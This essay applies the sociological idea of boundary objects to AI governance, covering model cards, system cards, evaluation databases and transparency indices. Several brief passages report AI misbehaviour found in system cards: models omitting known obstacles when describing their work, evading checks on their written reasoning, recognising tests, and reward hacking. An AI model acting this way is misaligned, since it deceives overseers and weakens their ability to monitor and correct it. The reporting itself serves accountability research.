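# Boundary objects in AI risk: how model cards, evaluations, thresholds and incident databases let opponents work together

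## What a boundary object is, and which camps dispute AI risk

A boundary object is something that several groups use in joint work although each understands it differently, such as a form, a map, a collection of specimens or a category. All the groups must be able to recognise it as the same thing, and each must have room to use it in its own way. Star, a sociologist, and Griesemer, a philosopher, developed the idea from the records of a natural history museum in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989). *Boundary Objects in Information Science* (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) reports that their article had more than 6,300 citations on Google Scholar by April 2016, and lists musical scores, cancer and water among the things that researchers have since described as boundary objects.

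People who disagree about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also share things of this kind. Developers publish model cards, documents that describe a model's uses, test results and limits. Companies and governments run the same tests for dangerous abilities, and researchers with opposed views use the same databases of AI accidents. Some of these people expect advanced AI to escape human control and kill on a vast scale. Others think this fear distracts from the discrimination and surveillance that AI already makes possible, and a third group thinks most restrictions on AI would do more harm than AI will. The museum study suggests how such people might work together and what might make them stop. Few scholars have applied it to AI documents and tests, so most parallels between the museum and AI are inferences.

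### The museum in Berkeley

Annie Montague Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She paid for the building, salaries and expeditions, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. Farms and towns were replacing California's wildlife, and she wanted a record of it before it disappeared. Her first director, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell, wanted to support his theory that changes in the environment drove natural selection. To do that, he needed to know which animals had lived together in which places over decades.

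Neither could do this alone. Amateur collectors brought in animals because they enjoyed camping and hunting, and because association with scientists made their conservation campaigns more credible. Backwoods trappers sold skins for cash. In a 1911 letter, Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which ruined the skull. The university's administrators were competing with older universities in the east and judged the museum by the money and prestige it brought in. When this annoyed Alexander, Grinnell reminded her that money was "the common standard" and told her not to resent it.

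The trappers never had to care about evolution, and Alexander took little interest in the content of Grinnell's theories. Star and Griesemer concluded that cooperation in science does not require consensus, and they attributed the museum's success without it to boundary objects and standardized methods.

They define boundary objects as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". A boundary object must also meet the information needs of every group that uses it, a condition later writers often drop. Its structure is loose when groups share it and tight when a single group uses it for its own work. At the museum they found four types of boundary object.

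A repository is an indexed pile of things, such as a library or the museum's own collection. Groups can each take what they want from it without having to agree on its purpose. Repositories help when groups use different units of analysis, such as when one person studies single animals and another studies all the species in a valley.

An ideal type is a description vague enough to fit many cases without matching any of them exactly. The museum's example was the concept of a species. No specimen matches it in every detail, but amateurs and professionals could both use it and mean roughly the same thing.

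Coincident boundaries are outlines that groups share but fill in differently, such as the outline of California. The collectors' and conservationists' maps of the state resembled ordinary road maps, with campsites and trails. The biologists drew the same outline and shaded it with "life zones", an ecological abstraction. The outline also pleased the administrators, whose university had a duty to serve the people of the state.

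A standardized form gathers the same kinds of information from many places. Collectors filled one in whenever they obtained an animal, so people in Berkeley could understand records made at remote camps.

The AI artifacts fit these types fairly well. An incident database resembles a repository, and a model card resembles a standardized form. A legal threshold set at a certain amount of training computation works like the outline of California, since people with quite different fears can accept the same line. These matches are approximate, because Star and Griesemer said that the types were analytic distinctions and that real objects mixed them.

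### "How", not "why"

Standardized methods have received much less attention than boundary objects, though Star and Griesemer treated the two as equally important. Grinnell's exacting rules for fieldwork required collectors to number everything from an expedition in a single series, record the altitude and county of each capture, and punctuate carefully. Collectors also had to write full notes, even about things that seemed worthless, because no one could foresee what later researchers would need.

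Grinnell and his staff turned specimens and field notes into lists of the species present at each place. They used the lists to map ecological zones, then overlaid maps of factors such as temperature and rainfall to find which best matched the limits of each animal's range. A specimen without a location was useless for this work. Collectors did not need to understand any of it, only to follow the rules. Star and Griesemer say that the method worked by "emphasizing how, and not what or why", so people who might have quarrelled about evolution could agree on a precise manual task.

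Grinnell could ask only so much of his collectors, who were already sleeping rough, outwitting animals and bribing farmers. If his rules had spoiled the fun, he would have lost his labour force. Star and Griesemer add that a protocol that simply imposes one group's vision on the rest is sure to fail.

Two organisations can likewise agree on how to run an AI test and record the score while disagreeing completely about what a high score implies. But most of the museum's participants shared the goal of preserving California's nature, and the museum could pay those who did not. AI governance may lack this advantage, because people who fear extinction and people who fear regulation have a much less obvious common goal.

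Star and Griesemer also departed from earlier sociologists of science, among them Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, who had described how a single scientist enlists allies by redefining their concerns so that they all depend on that scientist's work. At Berkeley, several people were trying to do this at once. Grinnell needed Alexander's money to develop his theory, while she needed his expertise to record a natural world that was disappearing. AI governance looks similar, since companies, campaigners and officials each try to make everyone else depend on their own tests or forms.

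### Corrections and objections

The concept's popularity worried Star because many writers had come to treat it as nothing more than interpretive flexibility, an object's capacity to mean different things to different groups. In *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l’origine d’un concept*, the French version of her essay "This Is Not a Boundary Object", Star (2010) insisted that the concept also includes both the work arrangements that give the object its form and the movement back and forth between the loose version that groups share and the tailored versions that each group uses.

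Her example was the American flag. Stoytcheva explains in *The American flag in context* that Star was less interested in people's different readings of the flag than in the networks of people whose work meets around it. According to the account of her essay in *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, boundary objects arise when communities with different interests must do some piece of work together. This is a demanding condition. Almost any well-known AI document means different things to different readers, so different readings alone do little to show that a document is a boundary object.

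Huvila and colleagues cite Star's view that an object stops working as a boundary object if the communities around it are too large and mixed, or too small and alike. They also report a distinction between objects that managers designate as bridges and objects that people actually use as bridges. When a company or ministry announces a common framework, the announcement shows that someone hoped it would be a bridge, but not whether people use it as one.

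Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, raised a different difficulty after a year observing the designers of a travelling museum exhibition. The concept of a boundary object fits groups that already have standards, but it explains little about how people without any begin to collaborate. Repositories have standardized indexes, forms are themselves standardized, and even atlases and state borders arguably depend on agreed ways of measuring and drawing. The exhibition designers had no such standards, and they used unfinished and disputed material, which Lee calls "boundary negotiating artifacts", to argue about where one group's job ended and another's began. Lee sees a continuum from these artifacts, used in novel work, to true boundary objects, used in routine work.

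Lee also thinks that the original study made cooperation look smoother than it was. The university archive had kept the papers of Grinnell and Alexander but few from the amateurs and trappers, a bias that Star and Griesemer admitted. Lee is also strict about what counts as a boundary object. Lee describes a study by Bechky in which engineers at a semiconductor equipment maker gave drawings to assemblers, who found them too abstract and needed spoken explanations or an actual part to look at. Bechky treated the drawings as boundary objects that sometimes failed, but Lee thinks they were never boundary objects, because they did not meet the assemblers' needs.

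The objection is strong for AI because most of the shared documents and tests are only a few years old, and people still disagree about what they should contain. Some may be negotiating artifacts that will eventually come into routine use, while others may remain in dispute.

The other main worry is power. Isto Huvila's *The politics of boundary objects* (2011) examined archaeological reports, which pass between communities with conflicting interests, and argued that such documents are a means of gaining authority over other groups. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)* quotes Huvila as saying that making or reshaping a boundary object is "always an attempt to make a hegemonic intervention". "Always" seems too strong for a collector's field form, although even there Grinnell decided which blanks to include. The same account reports that in 1999 Star and Geoffrey Bowker limited the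 concept to cases where the parties are relatively equal. Weights and measures imposed by a colonial government are therefore not a boundary object, even though everyone uses them.

Even a well-made boundary object may not last. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)* presents Star's later model as a cycle in which a boundary object becomes a standard, the standard leaves out some people's practices, and those people build new objects to deal with what it missed. In a passage Samuel Moore quotes, Star says it is "often administrators or regulatory agencies" who turn the object into a standard by trying to make its loose and tailored versions equivalent. Huvila and colleagues find that boundary objects survive changes to their own contents better than changes in the communities on either side.

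### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) draws a similar idea from constitutional law. It addresses a split between people concerned with near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and people concerned with the long-term effects of far more capable systems. Stix and Maas feared that this split would lead policymakers to treat the field as a set of interest groups. Nanotechnology had suffered in this way after a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003. By contrast, scientists who united against anti-ballistic missile systems helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them.

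As a remedy, Stix and Maas proposed the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a course of action without agreeing on the reasons for it. It suits cases where a practical problem cannot wait and the underlying dispute will not end soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement of this kind. For AI, they suggested policies on publishing research that could be misused, on military uses and on disinformation. One camp might support caution in publishing because criminals could use a new model to exploit vulnerable people, and the other because open publication could one day spread something catastrophic.

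They acknowledged that such an agreement can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits and a new question may suddenly break it. It is also a stopgap, and may cut short a conversation that would have led to a better policy. They considered the worst outcome to be agreement on a principle as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute and commits no one to anything.

Parties to an incompletely theorized agreement want the same policy for different reasons and know that they have made a deal, whereas users of a boundary object need not want the same outcome and may never have met. A trapper who sold a skin to the museum had agreed only to a price. Stix and Maas regard vagueness as a danger to manage, while Star and Griesemer thought a concept such as the species was useful precisely because it was fairly vague. These views conflict less than they seem to, because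 the species had precise uses in each group's own work and a slogan about responsible AI may have none. An AI certification scheme might begin as an agreement between camps and become a boundary object once companies, auditors and critics start to use it.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) makes the most direct use of Star and Griesemer's concept in the AI debate, and argues that "safety" is itself a boundary object. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a safe system was one that developers had audited and kept from causing harms such as discrimination in ordinary use. In SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, safety meant preventing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI nevertheless put civil rights, disruption to jobs, biological weapons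 and foreign use of American computing power under one heading.

Wang has reservations about this, because when "safety" includes rivalry with China, export controls on chips pass as a safety measure and people overlook the possibility that the rivalry itself raises the danger. Wang wants people to keep asking "safety for whom?" and cites Kamala Harris, then the American vice president. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, Harris asked rhetorically whether deepfake pornography made by an abusive partner was existential for the woman it threatened.

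By Star's later test, though, the word "safety" alone is a weak candidate for a boundary object. It has only interpretive flexibility, since people mean different things by it, just as they do by the flag. The executive order is a better candidate because it had a fixed text and several communities dealt with it.

### The four camps

The near-term and long-term labels are too crude for the present dispute. Stix and Maas cite Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone's suggestion that people differ along several scales: how capable the AI they have in mind is, what effects concern them, and how certain and extreme those effects are. Four camps account for most of the public argument, though many people fall between them.

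The catastrophic-risk camp holds that advanced AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so making it safe has to come first. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and that humanity will die. Much of the camp's research builds on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that restated the worry as engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another was how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check.

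The present-harms camp gives priority to the damage AI does now. Its best-known members include the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who showed in 2018 that commercial systems for guessing gender from photographs were less accurate for some combinations of sex and skin colour than for others. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks has described how automated social services create what she calls a "digital poorhouse". The camp holds that harmful systems usually reflect injustices in the institutions around them, which a better-specified goal would not fix. Its main arguments against the catastrophic-risk camp are that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting, and that fears about loss of control assume AI works much better than many deployed systems do. The usual reply, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument",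 is that demands for justice are hard to turn into instructions for an engineer.

People who hold the normal-technology view expect AI to spread through society as electricity and computers did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, described the view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what models can do from how quickly people and institutions adopt them, and argue that adoption sets the pace of change. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build powerful models, because they think restrictions concentrate power. A leap in what models can do would not directly refute their argument, which is mainly about adoption. The argument would be weakened more if AI systems began to do important work before organisations had adapted to them.

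Accelerationists believe that faster AI development does more good than harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and that safety rules tend to protect large companies from competition. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped found "effective accelerationism", an online movement with a similar outlook. Accelerationists often oppose the same bills as people who hold the normal-technology view, but Narayanan and Kapoor want much ordinary regulation that Andreessen does not.

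### How far the camps work together

Measurements exist only for the two research communities usually called "AI safety" and "AI ethics", which are closest to the catastrophic-risk and present-harms camps, respectively. The match is loose, since many people who study model safety do not expect a catastrophe.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then mapped who had written papers with whom. Of the collaborations between authors with at least two papers, 83.1% stayed within one community. Links between the communities also ran through few people, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides.

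Most of the concentration in that last figure comes from ordinary patterns of academic co-authorship. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. And 51% of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists. The separation is real, but Roytburg and Miller overstate it by calling it a "schism".

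The two fields publish mainly at different conferences, which explains some of it. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 conference papers, most technical safety work appears at the large machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Research on fairness, accountability and auditing appears mainly at three ethics conferences, which supplied only 2.5% of the papers in the study.

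When the AI ethics and AI safety communities do not collaborate, they mostly ignore each other. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), 75% of AI ethics papers never refer to AI safety. Of those that do, 5.5% reject its framing outright, compared with 0.9% of safety papers that refer to ethics. Outright rejection therefore occurs in little more than 1% of all AI ethics papers, and the academic dispute is much less heated than the public one.

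None of this measures the use of shared artifacts. Roytburg and Miller left out companies' technical reports, and two people can rely on the same database for years without writing a paper together. Star and Griesemer's museum study gives reason to look for that kind of cooperation at a distance, since the museum worked without a common idea of what its specimens were for. Roytburg and Miller hope for closer cooperation, and propose common benchmarks that would test a model's resistance to misuse and its fairness together, as parts of one property.

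### Labs and regulators

AI companies, or labs, are parties to the dispute but not a fifth camp. People from several camps work in them. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later co-founded Anthropic, one of the largest labs. But a lab has its own interests, whatever its staff believe. It has to sell its models, and Roytburg and Miller argue that the market rewards capability more directly than restraint. It may also publish safety documents to win customers' trust or to influence future regulation.

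The labs' closest counterpart at the Berkeley museum is Alexander. The labs pay for much of the work, own the models that everyone else wants to examine, and can refuse access. This makes Bowker and Star's condition of relative equality hard to meet in AI. If a lab alone decides what a document contains and its critics can only accept or reject it, the document may resemble the colonial weights and measures more than the collectors' maps.

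Regulators need things that officials can check and courts can enforce. A definition that each reader may interpret freely is of little use to them, so they have good reason to harden it, as Star described. They also answer to other parts of government. Wang shows with chip export controls that a measure can serve both national security and AI safety, and its supporters need not say which they care about more.

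### Questions to put to each artifact

Five questions follow for any document, test, number or database that the parties to the AI dispute share.

1. Who uses it, and for what? Praise or criticism from a camp does not count as use. A camp uses an artifact when some piece of its own work depends on it.
2. What is fixed? There should be some wording, procedure, number or index that all the users would recognise as the same, and someone decides what it is.
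3. What is left open? This may be the reason for having the artifact, the meaning of a result, or what anyone must do about it.
4. What joint action followed? The best evidence is something that needed contributions from more than one party, such as a test that a lab and a government ran together or a law that rival groups helped to write.
5. What broke? An artifact fractures when a group stops using it, when rival versions drift apart, or when people begin to dispute its meaning because money, a product launch or a legal duty now hangs on the answer.

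## Model cards and system cards

Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the model card in 2018 as a one- or two-page record, mainly to show whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people. The largest AI companies now publish far longer documents, which they usually call system cards. These report whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it behaves as its developer intended.

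### The original card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) argued that people were discovering the faults of AI models only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini's research with Timnit Gebru, for example, began after commercial face-recognition software failed to detect Buolamwini's face. Gebru also co-wrote the model card proposal, so model cards came from people now prominent in the present-harms camp.

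Mitchell and colleagues mainly demanded "disaggregated" results, meaning separate results for each group and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a model's failures on one group. They illustrated the point with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women in the company's offices were white and the Black workers in its factories were men, so Black women got neither kind of job. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it employed many women and many Black workers.

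"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. The first, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives results by age and gender. When the program labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The card lists amusements, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, as suitable uses and judging emotions as an unsuitable one. The second card is for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The program's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but its fifth version handled them much more evenly.

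Mitchell and colleagues expected seven kinds of reader, from developers comparing rival models to people affected by a model who might use the card to seek a remedy. They wrote that model reporting would "hold different meaning" for different readers. People who run a surveillance system, for instance, may care most about how often it misses someone, while the people it watches care about how often it picks out the wrong person. Mitchell and colleagues recommended that the card give both error rates and explain which one the developers had prioritized. Such a card comes close to Star and Griesemer's idea of a boundary object, since both groups can use the same two numbers without agreeing on whether the surveillance should exist.

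Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards strictly enough to prevent misleading ones. They therefore also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

### From error rates to weapons tests

In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies voluntarily committed at the White House to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), each report was to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on appropriate use, the results of adversarial testing, and effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias". The catastrophic-risk and present-harms camps could each find their own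 concern in this list without accepting that the other's was more urgent.

Much of the space in recent cards goes to dangerous capabilities and the model's own conduct. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card that OpenAI published in November for those two models. The table sets the nine original fields beside their nearest counterparts in his review. The matches are loose because OpenAI did not organise its card around the original fields.

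| Field in the 2018 card | What the developer fills in | Nearest counterpart in the GPT-6.2 card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type, licence | Safety overview; how OpenAI uses the models internally |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, uses to avoid | Safeguards against misuse, including resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Types of threat: biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement |
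| Metrics | Error rates, and the score that counts as a positive result | "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | OpenAI's tests, and findings by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body |
| Training data | Sources and make-up of the data, where the developer can give them | No heading in the review |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and by combination of groups | Results compared with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra |
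| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to life, steps to reduce harm | Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and whether people can monitor its reasoning |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, advice on use | Signs that the model recognises when it is in a test |

Some words have changed their meaning. In 2018, a "decision threshold" was the score above which the smile detector counted a face as smiling, while OpenAI's thresholds are levels of danger. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical threats. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's card from the same month, which Mowshowitz (2026) also reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers similar dangers and adds an assessment of model welfare,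 which concerns whether the model itself has interests that deserve protection.

The catastrophic-risk camp gained the most from these changes, since major releases now usually come with published tests for several of the dangers it fears. The documents still cover the present-harms camp's concerns but no longer centre on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a card from August 2026, includes tests on mental health and, for the first time, a set of tests devoted to users under 18. But no heading in Mowshowitz's review of the November card concerns error rates by race, sex or age, although Mowshowitz skips results that look as expected. The reason may be partly technical. Mitchell and colleagues thought the choice of groups should depend on a model's purpose, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose.

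The other two camps had less at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for the normal-technology view depends on how people adopt AI, and a company cannot report much about that on the day it releases a model. Accelerationists probably lost little, because a developer can publish a card and release the model anyway, and the capability scores help anyone who wants to build products on it.

### Data Cards: boundary objects inside one company

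Three Google researchers, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), designed a card for datasets, the collections of examples that developers use to train and test models. *Data Cards* describes this card as a boundary object, using Star and Griesemer's concept directly. Zaldivar had also worked on the original model card. Over two years, the three researchers helped 12 teams at one large technology company write 22 Data Cards. They reported that engineers, product managers and policy staff could all use the same card, each in their own vocabulary, and make their own decisions "without consensus".

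One team, for example, had drawn 100,000 boxes around people in 30,000 photographs and labelled each person's apparent gender and age. While writing the card, the team noted that almost 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The company's ethics reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable, a question the team had not thought to address because it knew the data well. The team explained that such figures were fairly typical and that many of the people appeared tiny, with 30% of the boxes covering less than 1% of the picture. It then added a section on box sizes to the card.

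This is good evidence that a card can help people in different professions work together, but these people shared an employer and an interest in finishing the dataset. Pushkarna and colleagues also restricted the readership to people with access to technical expertise, and recommended other kinds of document for ordinary product users. That restriction makes it much easier to meet every reader's information needs, as a boundary object must, but a company that publishes a model card cannot choose its readers this way.

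The cards began to diverge even inside one company. Teams often copied a finished card, errors included, instead of starting from the blank template. They deleted questions that seemed irrelevant, reworded others, and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Once a team had deleted a useful question, nobody could recover it from that copy, and realigning the copies with the template took a great deal of work. Grinnell had avoided this problem at the Berkeley museum by imposing exacting rules on his collectors.

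### What readers outside the companies wanted

*Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who worked on AI policy or advocacy. Thirteen came from civil society and six from law or regulation, and all but three were in the United States. In hour-long sessions between July and October 2023, participants first imagined a "magic paper" that would answer any question about an AI system. They then chose a real model card or similar document and thought aloud as they read it. Finally, they discussed scenarios in which companies might be held accountable for their systems in other ways.

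Participants valued the documents but thought they treated the people AI affects as secondary. Model cards focused on accuracy, and one civil-society researcher objected that "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." This criticism also applies to the original card, because equal error rates do not help people who do not want the system at all. Other participants wanted to know who had decided that there was a problem for AI to solve, or how much the company had paid the workers who labelled its data.

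Several participants suspected that companies published cards for their most presentable models and kept quiet about ones with problems. One reason was that describing a possible harm shows the company knew about it, which gives its lawyers grounds to object. Some participants also thought that the cards shifted responsibility for safe use onto the user. A civil-society attorney suggested that companies used them to "head off stronger regulation".

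One participant called transparency "the least controversial thing" that policymakers and civil society could ask for, and doubted that it made companies behave better. If that participant is right, model cards may have broad support partly because they require little of anyone. Stix and Maas had the same worry about vague principles, although a model card at least contains claims that a reader can dispute.

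Interviews like these can show what readers believe about companies' motives but can't establish the motives themselves. Kawakami and colleagues did the research at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part for that reason, so the sample may be friendlier to industry than the field as a whole. Participants discussed documents about systems such as face detection, sentiment analysis and Instagram's feed, so their complaints apply only partly to the system cards of 2026. For instance, the White House commitments addressed selective publication by covering every major new model.

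### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it did not publish a model card. On 2 April, the company told *Fortune* that a report was "forthcoming", but Nolan and Kahn reported a week later that none had appeared. They pointed out that Google had promised such reports at the White House, under the G7's October 2023 code of conduct, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

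Google published a six-page card in mid-April, three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager". It lacked detailed results from attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for biological weapons. Bankston inferred that Google had either not finished its tests or decided to withhold the results until the full launch. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It said the model was still a "preview" and that a fuller report would come with the final version. A longer report appeared in late June.

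In August, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had not answered when *Fortune* asked whether the institute had tested the model, so the critics got one fact they had asked for, although Google might have disclosed it anyway.

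The critics did not need to agree on what made Gemini dangerous, or whether it was dangerous at all. PauseAI fears much more drastic outcomes than most think tanks or members of parliament do, but all of them could see that Google had released a model without a card, and all could appeal to the same promise. A missing card was easier to agree on than a card with disputed contents would have been, because judging whether a document exists requires no expertise.

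There was less agreement about what counted as a release. Google distinguished a preview from a final version even though the public could already use the preview. It also planned to report "once per model family", and Bankston feared that this would leave out versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently. OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1, which it released that April, saying that it was "not a frontier model" because some of OpenAI's other models scored higher. Companies began to dispute the terms of a promise that had seemed clear once a launch date depended on it. Bankston wanted lawmakers to set clear requirements, as California later did.

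### Scores for disclosure

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score large AI developers each year on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training data or its tests for risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

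The 18-point fall in 2025 came partly from changes in how the index was compiled. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the indicators changed for the first time that year, and the researchers made several of them harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score at 14. The rise in 2024 also came partly from a change of method, which let companies earn points by giving the researchers previously unpublished information.

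Other evidence of a decline is harder to explain away. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report to the index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Five of the largest developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

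The index is also linked to the normal-technology view through Kapoor, who co-wrote the 2025 edition, and Narayanan, who sits on the advisory board. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about a group of subjects that included how people use their models and how this use affects the economy. People debating adoption need evidence on both. Companies were more willing to disclose tests for dangerous abilities, though seldom in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

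### Long cards and tests that do not match

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that buyers would use cards to compare models, as engineers compare datasheets for electronic components, but this has become very difficult. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, containing about 476,000 words, for *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, an article in the newsletter *Free Systems*. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the length of Anthropic's June 2026 card for those models as 319 pages.

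Length matters more because the cards differ in content. Campsie and colleagues found that some companies reported dozens of numerical tests and others a handful, and that some concentrated on ability and others on safety. Two companies that used the same benchmark might run different parts of it, or allow their models different tools or amounts of reasoning, so their scores were not comparable. Many companies had good reasons to invent new tests, because the best models were approaching full marks on the old ones. But each new test made it harder to compare a model with competing and earlier models.

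As an experiment, Campsie and colleagues condensed the most useful findings for each model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. This restores the brevity of the original proposal, but someone has to decide which few facts to keep, and people from different camps would choose differently.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of about 102,000 test results from 5,816 models. Each result has a single record, which readers can see in a research view or a summary view. The research view lists technical gaps, such as an unreported temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). The summary view, for regulators and other non-specialists, describes the same gap as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Few AI documents come so close to Star's movement between shared and tailored versions, although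 Reuel and colleagues have not yet studied systematically how people use the cards.

The database also shows how little there is to compare. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of scores lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of all pairings of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. For 180 pairings, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic details, and the developers supplied none. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. A standardized form is supposed to make records from different places comparable, and the cards have mostly failed to do this.

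### Are the cards marketing?

Kawakami and colleagues' participants suspected that companies publish cards to improve their image, and there is some evidence that cards help to attract users. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 model cards, included a controlled experiment in which adding cards to models had a moderate effect on downloads. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped for a similar incentive, with developers publishing cards because informed customers wanted them. A commercial motive gives developers a reason to choose flattering tests, even if what the card reports is true.

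Critical ratings are weak evidence of candour, because admitting that a model is dangerous can also make it look impressive. OpenAI warned in its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems. It also called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. A customer could read the warning as further proof of that capability.

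Reports of bad behaviour are stronger evidence, because they have no obvious appeal to customers. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI reported that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. It also reported that they were worse at resisting jailbreaks and that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for its openness about the self-improvement rating, but used the company's own results to criticise it. OpenAI had reported that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argued that this meant OpenAI was losing ground, because more capable models are harder to control and better at recognising tests.

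Outsiders can also use a card to discover what a company has done to its product. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its card for Claude Fable 5 that it had made the model less effective at helping people develop rival frontier models. In an online discussion titled *System Card*, a reader quoted the company's statement that these restrictions "will not be visible to the user". The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the company revised the document two days after publication. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a web copy of the card, the new version describes a safeguard that passes such requests to one of the company's Opus models instead. The timing does not prove that complaints caused the change, but without the card, users would have had little chance of learning about the restrictions.

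It is therefore too sweeping to dismiss the longest system cards as marketing, though the charge may be fair for many shorter ones. But in all these cases, the critics relied on what a company had chosen to disclose or publicly promised to disclose. Mowshowitz could dispute how OpenAI interpreted its results, but a reader who doubts the results themselves has to rerun the test, and developers rarely publish the settings needed to do so.

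## Incident databases and incident reporting

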